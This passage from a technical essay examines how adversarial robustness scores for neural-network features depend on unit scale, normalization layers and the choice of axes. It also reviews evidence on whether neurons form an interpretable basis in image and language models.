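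Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how this rescaling affects a related score, activation variance, which some pruning methods use to choose which units to keep. Asiaee took a small CIFAR-10 network with 256 penultimate units, multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its readout weights by the same factor. The class scores changed by less than $10^{-5}$, but the highest-variance halves of the units before and after rescaling had an overlap of only 0.35 (units in both sets divided by units in either), compared with about 0.33 for two random halves. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was still only 0.37. Asiaee did not test shifts under attack, but rescaling multiplies a unit's shift and its standard deviation by the same factor, so a ranking by raw shift should be about as easy to scramble.

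Training doesn't choose the scaling factors at random, though. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that in ReLU networks trained from small initial weights, each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors stay nearly equal in length. A unit with large incoming weights then also has large outgoing ones, so a large raw shift is a partial sign of influence on the output. Raw shift is therefore more informative in practice than the symmetry suggests, but this depends on how the network was trained, and rescaling the network afterwards removes the link.

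### Ways to remove the scale

Rescaling by a factor $c$ doesn't change a score if $c$ cancels. This happens when we divide the shift by a quantity proportional to $c$, or multiply it by one inversely proportional to $c$.

| Score | Effect of rescaling the unit by $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | Grows by $c$ | How far does the activation move in this copy of the network? |
| Shift ÷ standard deviation | None | How large is the movement compared with the unit's ordinary variation? |
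| Shift ÷ range | None | How much of the span seen on clean data can an attack cover? |
| Shift ÷ mean activation | None | How large is the movement compared with the unit's usual level? |
| Shift × readout weight | None | How much can this unit alone change the class score? |

Passing this test doesn't make the scores interchangeable. Take three penultimate features of a two-class network:

| | A | B | C |
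|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Readout weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Shift ÷ standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Shift × readout weight | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

From most to least sensitive, the features rank A, B, C by raw shift; C, B, A by standardized shift; and B, A, C by shift times readout weight. If we divide A by 40, its shift becomes 0.05, its standard deviation 0.1 and its readout weight 4. A now ranks last by raw shift, but its standardized shift is still 0.5 and its shift times readout weight is still 0.2.

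The disagreement between the last two rows has a simple source:

$$\text{shift}\times|w|\;=\;\frac{\text{shift}}{\sigma}\;\times\;\sigma|w|.$$

The factor $\sigma|w|$ is the amount by which the feature normally makes the class score vary. It is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and only 0.01 for C. An attack can push C five standard deviations from its clean value, which no ordinary image is likely to do, but the readout barely responds. (Asiaee's alternative pruning score is the square of $\sigma|w|$, with the length of the unit's readout weights as $|w|$ when there are many classes. It kept exactly the same units after every rescaling.)

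Of the two measures, the standardized shift is the right one for the robustness of the feature itself. Ilyas and colleagues fix every feature's variance at one to make their definitions independent of scale, and for a linear feature, robust usefulness is usefulness (at most 1) minus the standardized shift. If A, B and C are linear, then regardless of their readout weights, B and C cannot be robust, and A is robust only if its usefulness exceeds 0.5.

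The product is the better score for finding which units an attacker could use against this particular classifier. With more than two classes, the relevant weight is the difference between the unit's weights for the predicted class and for a rival, as in Suri and Evans's $\Delta$. Units in earlier layers have outgoing weights instead of a readout weight. *H-Neurons* (2025) rates a neuron in a language model by the length of the vector it adds to the model's hidden state, divided by the length of the whole hidden state. Replacing the neuron's activation with its worst-case shift would give a sensitivity score that does not depend on the neuron's scale.

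The product also has a weakness that the standardized shift doesn't share, because it falls when a unit's outgoing weights are split between copies. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies as another way to preserve a network's function. If we do this to B, each copy has a readout weight of 0.3 and a product of 0.15, so A moves into first place with 0.2. The standardized shift of each copy is still 1.0. Judged by the product, a network that spreads one pattern over many similar units will therefore seem to have no influential units, even if an attack moves them all together.

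Comparing products across networks requires a further correction, because multiplying every readout weight and bias by ten makes every product ten times as large without changing any prediction. *Caliber* (2026) adds noise to the scores a model returns and handles the same problem by dividing the noise by the model's median margin, where the margin is the difference between the two highest class scores. The median margin can be ten times larger in one image network than in another.

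Range and mean activation are useful in fewer cases. The range depends only on the inputs with the highest and lowest values, so it tends to grow with the dataset. The mean suits activations that are never negative, but it fails for a pre-activation, whose mean can be close to zero. Adding a constant to the feature and correcting the readout's bias to match also changes the mean, but not the standard deviation or the range.

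### What measurements exist

No published experiment appears to rank the same units by their shift under attack with each of these normalizations. In the closest evidence for units within one layer, Zhang and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation between raw movement and the product of activation and readout weight. Other measurements compare whole layers.

To compare layers of different scale, Zhang and colleagues divided each channel's movement on an image by its clean activation on that image, then averaged. The results for an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on whether they read the channel before or after its ReLU:

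| Layer | Before ReLU, budget 2/255 | After ReLU, budget 2/255 | Before ReLU, budget 8/255 | After ReLU, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.48 | 1.18 | 9.96 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 5.84 | 1.42 | 9.12 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 20.60 | 1.54 | 20.59 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 11.11 | 1.88 | 15.83 |

Layer 13 is the most sensitive before the ReLU, but layer 12 is the most sensitive after it. A ReLU can't increase the distance between two values, so unless another layer sits in between, the higher ratios after the ReLU come entirely from smaller denominators. A few clean images on which a channel's activation is near zero can dominate the average. That would also explain why layer 12's ratio after the ReLU is the same at both budgets, although one budget is four times the other. Dividing by the channel's average activation over all images would avoid most of this problem.

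*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a similar ratio for a whole layer, dividing the length of the change in the activation vector by the length of the clean vector. Rescaling the entire layer doesn't change this ratio, but rescaling one unit can. If a single unit is multiplied by a very large factor, it accounts for nearly all of both lengths, and the layer's ratio approaches that unit's own.

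The clearest measurement of a scale effect comes from OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, then measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to bring the classifier's accuracy below 60%. After 36,000 training steps, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early ones, but the typical size of an activation also grew about eightfold from early to late layers. When noise was measured relative to activation size, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training.

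Normalizing by activation size also removed an apparent loss of robustness over time. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average tolerated noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units, but rose slightly relative to activation size, from 13.8 to 15.0.

Normalization doesn't always change the ranking. In a comparison of three versions of the model, each fine-tuned on different text, the most fragile version tolerated noise of 2.90, against 4.11 and 4.63 for the others. After normalization the figures were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the most fragile version and the others shrank by about two thirds.

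These tests scored layers, and they used random noise inside the network rather than worst-case changes to the input. Reblitz-Richardson recommends raw noise for comparisons within one layer because both sides then have the same layer scale. That advice doesn't apply to comparing two units in a layer, since each unit has its own scale.

### Where the standard deviation misleads

If a unit hardly varies, even a tiny movement produces a very large standardized shift. The nearly constant units that Suri and Evans found could therefore fill the top of a ranking. If a unit never varies and can't be moved, its score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

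A common fix is to keep the denominator from getting too small, for example by using $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ with a fixed $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, C's score drops from 5 to 0.98, the same as B's. But a fixed $\tau$ makes the score depend on scale again. If we multiply C by ten and divide its readout weight by ten, its score rises to 4.5. It is safer to leave the standardized shift unchanged and also report $\sigma|w|$, which this rescaling doesn't change. C's $\sigma|w|$ is only 0.01, so the fragile feature hardly affects this readout.

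The standardized shift is hard to estimate for features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature outputs 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, and an attack can shift it by 0.3. Its true standard deviation is 0.032, so its standardized shift is 9.5. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the feature has a 37% chance of never being active, which would make the estimated deviation zero and the score infinite. If it is active once, the score is 9.5, and if it is active twice, 6.7. Many SAE features are rarely active, and for them it may be better to divide the shift by the feature's average value when it is active. This gives a score of 0.3 in the example, which is also unaffected by rescaling and doesn't depend on how rare the feature is.

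The opposite error occurs with heavy-tailed features, which occasionally take extreme values. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 on 999 images and the value 100 on one more, its standard deviation over all 1,000 is 3.3, so that one image cuts the standardized shift by 70%. Dividing by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) prevents this, but it fails for any feature that is off on more than three quarters of the inputs, because the range is then zero.

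The choice of data can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 over a balanced two-class dataset. The first has a usefulness of 0.9 and a worst-case shift of 0.3, and the second has a usefulness of 0.1 and a shift of 0.4. Dividing each shift by the overall standard deviation makes the second feature look more sensitive. Within each class, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.44$ for the first and $\sqrt{1-0.1^2}=0.99$ for the second (assuming the same spread in both classes). Dividing by these instead gives 0.69 and 0.40, so the first looks more sensitive. Most of the first feature's variation is between the classes, and that variation is missing from a dataset with only one class. Computing standard deviations on a narrow set of images, such as photographs of dogs, therefore tends to overstate the fragility of the features that separate dogs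 from other things.

### Batch normalization

*Batch normalization* builds a division by the standard deviation into the network. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, write it for one unit's pre-activation $h$ as

$$\tilde h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\kappa$ is a small constant. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples. The network also keeps a moving average of them, as *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) explains, and uses these stored values at test time.

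With stored values, the layer multiplies each unit by a constant, $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}$, and adds another constant. Each unit's output has a standard deviation of about $|\gamma|$ on clean data, so its raw shift after the layer is about $|\gamma|$ times its standardized shift. Suppose we insert such a layer between A, B, C and the readout, with every $\gamma$ equal to 1 and $\kappa$ negligible. The raw shifts become 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0. To keep the predictions the same, we change the readout weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01 and adjust the bias. The order of the features by raw shift, from largest to smallest, is C, B, A after the layer and A, B, C before it. The layer does not change their standardized shifts.

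Raw scores in a network with batch normalization are therefore closer to standardized ones, but $\gamma$ differs from unit to unit, and its scale is as arbitrary as that of the weights. If a ReLU follows, we can multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $c$ and divide the outgoing weights by $c$, and the same proof shows that the network's output doesn't change. The ReLU also changes the standard deviation, so standardizing a score for its output requires the standard deviation measured after the ReLU.

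Scoring features with the layer still in training mode is a more serious mistake. Galloway and colleagues point out that replacing one example in a batch then changes the representation of every other example. A unit's activation therefore depends on the whole batch rather than on one input, so it isn't a feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. An attack on a whole batch could also change the unit's activation on one image by altering the others.

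Theoretical results on batch normalization reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network's greatest sensitivity to its input can grow exponentially with depth, even without ReLUs or weight matrices that stretch their inputs. The input in this result is a whole batch, normalized with its own statistics. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) proves that normalization can reduce a network's sensitivity exponentially, but assumes large variances. With $\gamma=1$, the layer multiplies a change by roughly $1/\sigma$, which shrinks it when $\sigma$ is above 1 and amplifies it when $\sigma$ is below 1. In a trained network with stored statistics, the multipliers are known, so neither theorem is needed. An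 attack on the feature includes these multipliers automatically, and a verifier can treat the layer as an exact affine step.

This also clarifies why Benz and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization are often less robust. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Galloway and colleagues measured 27% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack without batch normalization and 10% with it. The layer's test-time rescaling can't be the direct cause, because we could absorb its constants into the preceding weights and get exactly the same outputs without the layer. The difference must come from training, which produces different weights and features when the layer is present.

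### Layer normalization

Language models mostly use *layer normalization* or a close variant, which calculates the mean and standard deviation over the activations in a single vector rather than over many examples. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), which both normalize to (−1.22, 0, 1.22) without the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

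If the third activation rises from 3 to 9, the vector changes from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2, 9), with mean 4 and standard deviation 3.56, and the normalized output becomes (−0.84, −0.56, 1.40). The first two normalized values change by 0.38 and 0.56, although their activations before normalization are the same. An attack on the first feature's normalized value can therefore work by changing the third activation, even if an attack on the first activation before normalization fails.

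*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) gives the derivatives of this operation in matrix form. For a vector of $d$ activations with standard deviation $s$ and normalized values $z_1,\dots,z_d$, the effect of activation $j$ on a different feature $i$ works out as

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}=-\frac{1+z_i z_j}{s\,d}.$$

With thousands of activations, one neighbour usually has a tiny effect because its influence is divided by $d$. The effect can be substantial if both normalized values are very large, or if an input change moves many neighbours in a coordinated way, as attacks tend to do.

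The rescaling symmetry doesn't hold for a single activation that feeds into layer normalization. Multiplying the activation by $c$ changes the mean and standard deviation, which changes every other normalized feature, and adjusting one unit's outgoing weights can't undo this. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the symmetry only for networks without normalization layers. The symmetry holds again after the normalization, because we can multiply one feature's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$.

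Dividing by $s$ also gives more weight to inputs where $s$ is small. Suppose the vector's standard deviation is 0.5 on one input and 2 on another. Before normalization, the attack can shift feature P by 0.2 on the first input only, and feature Q by 0.4 on the second only. Q has the larger average shift, 0.2 against 0.1. If the mean and $s$ stay roughly constant during the attack, normalization changes P's shift to 0.4 and Q's to 0.2, so the averages become 0.2 for P and 0.1 for Q. P now ranks as more sensitive only because it moves on the input where the other activations are closer together.

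We don't know how often normalization reorders features in a real model. Benz and colleagues found that layer normalization lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_2$ attack from 29.2% to 7.2%, but they compared whole networks that had learned different features. To test whether the ranking changes, an experiment would have to attack the same features of one trained model before and after its normalization layer.

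## Does the score depend on which directions are called features?

Standardizing a score removes the effect of a unit's scale, but we can also rotate a whole representation without changing any prediction. Let $r$ be the representation of an input and $W$ the weights of the readout, so that the class scores are $Wr$ plus constants. Let $Q$ be a rotation, which means that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. If we replace $r$ with $Qr$ and $W$ with $WQ^\top$, the class scores become

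$$(WQ^\top)(Qr)=W(Q^\top Q)\,r=Wr$$

plus the same constants. This holds for every input, attacked or not, so the classifier is exactly as accurate and as robust as before. But each coordinate of $Qr$ is a mixture of the old coordinates, with its own usefulness and its own worst-case shift.

### The two-feature example, rotated by 45 degrees

In the running example, the budget is 0.1 in $\ell_2$ norm, and the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a robust usefulness of 0.5 and $-0.4$. Take these two coordinates as the representation and rotate them by 45 degrees:

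$$z_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

(The sign of $z_2$ makes it correlate positively with the label.) The class means of $z_1$ are $\pm(0.6+0.06)/\sqrt2=\pm0.467$, and those of $z_2$ are $\pm(0.6-0.06)/\sqrt2=\pm0.382$.

The standard deviations depend on the covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two are independent within each class, but both tend to be higher when $y=+1$, so over the whole dataset their covariance is $0.6\times0.06=0.036$. The variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are therefore $(1+0.01\pm2\times0.036)/2$, or 0.541 and 0.469. Both weight vectors have length one, so the worst-case shift is still 0.1 for each feature.

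| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±0.6 | ±0.06 | ±0.467 | ±0.382 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.736 | 0.685 |
| Usefulness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Standardized shift | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The list no longer contains the non-robust feature, although $z_1$ and $z_2$ together carry the same information as $x_1$ and $x_2$. All the scores are exact and standardized, so a weak attack, a loose certificate or the choice of normalization cannot explain the difference.

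The classifier is still fragile. If the values in each class follow a normal distribution, the best linear readout is $s=x_1+10x_2$, which in the new coordinates is $s=7.78z_1-6.36z_2$. In either set of coordinates, this classifier is right on 86% of clean inputs but only 57% after the worst allowed change. Two robust features can make up a fragile classifier because the readout subtracts one from the other, which cancels most of the $x_1$ they share and leaves a large multiple of $x_2$.

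Repairing the classifier by deleting non-robust features would mean deleting $x_2$ from the first list. The remaining feature classifies 77% of clean inputs and 73% of attacked ones correctly. The second list has no non-robust features to delete. Keeping only $z_1$ would work slightly better, at 79% and 74%, but the scores give no reason to drop $z_2$, because it is robust.

Choosing different angles for the axes gives different lists. In the table below, the second row uses the principal components, the axes along which the data vary most and least. In the third row, the first axis runs along the line between the two class means, so the second feature has no relation to the label.

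| Rotation | First feature: usefulness | First feature: robust usefulness | Second feature: usefulness | Second feature: robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 2.1° | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.66 |
| 5.7° | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.89 |
| 45° | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

A rotation of less than six degrees is enough to turn the useful non-robust feature into a useless one. In this example, a direction of length one has positive robust usefulness exactly when its class means are more than 0.1 from zero, because the attack can move the feature's value by at most 0.1. About four fifths of all rotations therefore give a list in which no feature has negative robust usefulness.

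With more dimensions, the lists can differ much more. Suppose the input has 100 coordinates, which we use directly as the representation, and the class means are two opposite vectors of length 0.6. If the first axis points along these vectors, the first feature has class means of ±0.6 and is robust, and the other 99 are useless. If we rotate the axes so that they all make the same angle with the class means, every feature has class means of $\pm0.6/\sqrt{100}=\pm0.06$. At a budget of 0.1, all 100 features are useful and non-robust.

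### Goh's mixture

Goh found the same weakness while looking for useful, non-robust features among linear functions of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. Goh started with the singular vectors of the data, which are image patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Patterns with fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh therefore constructed such features in two ways.

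The first adds up many fragile features that each predict the label weakly. For example, 100 coordinates might be independent given the label, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and class means of ±0.008. Each has a usefulness of only 0.08, but their sum has a usefulness of 0.63. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the sum has a robust usefulness of $-0.16$. Everything in the sum that predicts the label is fragile, which is what most people mean by a non-robust feature.

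The second construction blends a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. We can show this numerically by adding a third coordinate $x_3$ to the running example, with mean zero, standard deviation 0.1 and no relation to the label or to $x_1$.

| Feature | Usefulness | Standardized shift | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| $x_3$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
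| $0.1x_1+0.9x_3$ | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.23 |

The blend is useful and non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but all of its usefulness comes from $x_1$, which is robust, and almost all of its fragility comes from $x_3$, which has no predictive value. Rotating the $x_1$ and $x_3$ axes by 6.3 degrees makes this blend one of the two axes, which puts it on the list. Goh called this a flaw in the definition and said that finding a definition that separates the two constructions is an open problem.

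Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiments rule out the second construction as an explanation of their results, even though their definitions don't. Their argument uses the version of the relabelling experiment that always replaces a class's label with the same wrong one. Suppose a network relied on the blend. An attack that flips the blend mainly changes $x_3$, so in the relabelled data $x_3$ agrees with the new label while $x_1$ still agrees with the old one. A new network trained on these data would learn to use $x_3$, which doesn't help on unaltered images, and to use $x_1$ the wrong way round. It should then do worse than chance on the ordinary test set, but the actual network did far better than chance.

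This is a good answer for a network's features taken together, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about any particular unit. A penultimate-layer unit could have a usefulness of 0.45 and a robust usefulness of $-0.23$ whether it is a sum of weak, fragile patterns or a blend of a sound pattern with noise.

### What a ReLU fixes

So far, nothing has made one set of axes better than another. In a real network, however, the neuron basis (the coordinates in which each axis is one unit) is special because the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

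The linear readout can undo a rotation of the layer after the ReLU, but rotating the layer before the ReLU usually changes the function. Suppose two units have pre-activations $(1,-1)$, which the ReLU turns into $(1,0)$. If we first apply the 45-degree rotation above, the pre-activations become $(0,1.41)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$, and no change to the next layer's weights can correct this for every input.

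We can work out exactly which changes of coordinates a ReLU allows. Suppose that an invertible matrix $M$ applied before the ReLU has the same effect as some matrix $N$ applied after it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Mu)=N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)\quad\text{for every } u.$$

Let $e_j$ be the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Setting $u=-e_j$ makes the right side zero, so column $j$ of $M$ can't contain a negative number. Setting $u=e_j$ then shows that $N=M$. Finally, $u=e_i-e_j$ gives

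$$\max(0,\;M_{ki}-M_{kj})=M_{ki}$$

for every row $k$, which fails if $M_{ki}$ and $M_{kj}$ are both positive. Each row therefore has only one positive entry, and so does each column, because $M$ is invertible. Such a matrix can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Neither operation affects a unit's standardized shift or robust usefulness. If we decide that features are units, these scores are well defined for a given layer.

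The layer that computes the units thus singles out their axes, but the readout does not. The proof also assumes that pre-activations take every combination of signs, which may not be true of a given network. In the running example, one network could have the units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+5)$, and another could have $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+5)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2+5)$. If the classes are normally distributed, $x_1$ falls below $-5$ on fewer than one input in ten million, and the other three variables do so even more rarely. All four ReLUs therefore almost always pass their inputs on unchanged. With matching readouts, the two networks make the same predictions on practically every input, yet the first network's units score 0.50 and $-0.40$ and the second's score 0.50 and 0.41. Even the rule "score only real units" can therefore give two answers for one function, although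 this becomes harder the more often units switch on and off.

Which layer we score matters too, especially in a transformer. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. About half of the layers are *MLPs*, which compute a large set of neurons from the stream, apply a nonlinear function to each, and project the result back into the stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the MLP neurons a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinates, because rotating them would change the effect of the nonlinear function. By this definition, the outputs the MLP adds to the stream don't have a privileged basis.

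A transformer's residual stream has no preferred set of axes. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation. In Llama models, the normalization before each layer divides the vector by its root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length, and the next weights can absorb the learned scale factors that follow. We could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs. This means a robustness score for coordinate 1,000 of the stream describes an arbitrary axis, unlike a score for an MLP neuron. Among image classifiers, the same caution applies to vision transformers, whose penultimate layer is usually the normalized residual stream, but not to ResNets, whose penultimate units are averages of ReLU channels.

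### Do image networks use the neuron axes?

A ReLU makes the neuron axes different from other directions, but that doesn't mean they correspond to meaningful features. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples, provides the best-known evidence against treating these axes as special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly activate a single unit, then did the same for random combinations of units. The images for a random combination had as much in common as those for a single unit, and the researchers concluded that the two can't be told apart. If this is right, scores for single units are no more meaningful than scores for any rotated set of axes.

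*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the claim by applying random rotations to a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. It compared the image regions where a feature was active with regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as a material or an object, and looked for the best detector of each concept before and after rotation. For most concepts, the best single unit matched the labelled regions better than the best rotated feature did, and rotation significantly reduced the overall number of matches. Rotation loses no information, so the drop shows that training had lined up some concepts with the units.

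*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a later study of AlexNet, compares neurons with the principal components of the activations and finds that the components account better for the network's behaviour and make more sense to people. This is compatible with the rotation experiment because principal components are not random directions, and neurons can be better than a typical set of axes but worse than a carefully chosen one. There are therefore at least two reasonable lists of features to score for robustness. In the running example, moving from the original axes to the principal components changed the second feature's score from $-0.40$ to $-0.66$.

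### The argument about language models

In language models, the main objection to treating neurons as features has been *polysemanticity*, the tendency of one neuron to respond to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to both web styling and conversational prose. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemanticity as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons.

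The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, argues that this can arise in training when the features are rare enough that they seldom interfere with one another. Under superposition, no rotation could give a complete list of features, because a rotation has only as many axes as there are neurons. A neuron's robustness score would also be hard to interpret, because the neuron could mix a robust pattern with an unrelated fragile one, as in Goh's blend. SAEs are meant to recover the separate directions.

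In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right form. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, as few as a circuit of SAE features needs. Under the standard method of choosing units, circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than circuits made of its neurons.

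The output is a linear function of the neurons, so this is close to comparing one computation in two sets of coordinates, although it isn't an exact rotation because the output has fewer coordinates than there are neurons. A difference this large is still hard to explain if the neuron axes are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues suspect that the privileged basis causes the difference.

A second line of evidence comes from *transcoders*, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features line up with neurons, although nothing forces them to. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, neuron features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations in late layers.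 In early layers of the two models they traced layer by layer, the share was near zero.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders more than once to see which features came back. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in another training run, compared with roughly 9% of the others. If a feature exists in only one dictionary, its robustness score can't be reproduced with another. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the model. That is too strong for their largest dictionary, with about a million features, where slightly more than half of the 22,000 recurring features matched no neuron. Still, only about 1% of the non-neuron features in that dictionary recurred.

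*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. One such neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later became common, keeping the training data and model size the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

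Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood part of top models at less than 0.01%.

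Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either one function or one that matters far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

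These figures show that neurons can be described, but not that they are easier to describe than other directions, which is what Szegedy and colleagues had disputed. Testing this requires random directions as a control. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neuron functions, so the two can be compared directly. The 95% accuracy can't settle the question because it compares texts, not directions.

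Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect is the same each time. Their result does not show whether a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions.

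A single neuron is also not necessarily the best direction for a given purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Results from *sparse probing*, which looks for a few features that predict a concept, are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did at least as well as transcoder features on a standard set of tasks. For specific two-word phrases, however, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

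*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) questions whether the sparsity result carries over to other models. The study measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families that don't use mixture-of-experts. A list of neurons is therefore less useful for explaining a larger model, which relies on far more of them at once, though individual neurons could still have clear functions.

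The evidence favours neurons over random axes in the later MLP layers of language models and in at least some image networks. It is weaker for early layers, and it doesn't show that neurons are better than every other set of directions.

### Interpretable features need not be robust

These interpretability studies measure circuit size, loss, agreement with human concepts or the quality of descriptions. None appears to report how far a bounded change to the input can move a neuron. The closest is a test in which Tigges and colleagues had agents write text to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The agents exceeded the highest activation found in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like an attack, this was a search for an extreme input, but the agents could write any text, with no perturbation budget. The result therefore shows how strongly a neuron can activate, but doesn't measure how easily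 a small change to the input moves it.

A feature's interpretability also doesn't determine its robustness. In the running example, $x_2$ is a single input coordinate, as simple as a feature can be, but it is fragile, while the mixture $z_1$ is robust. A neuron with a perfect one-line description could have a standardized shift of 5.

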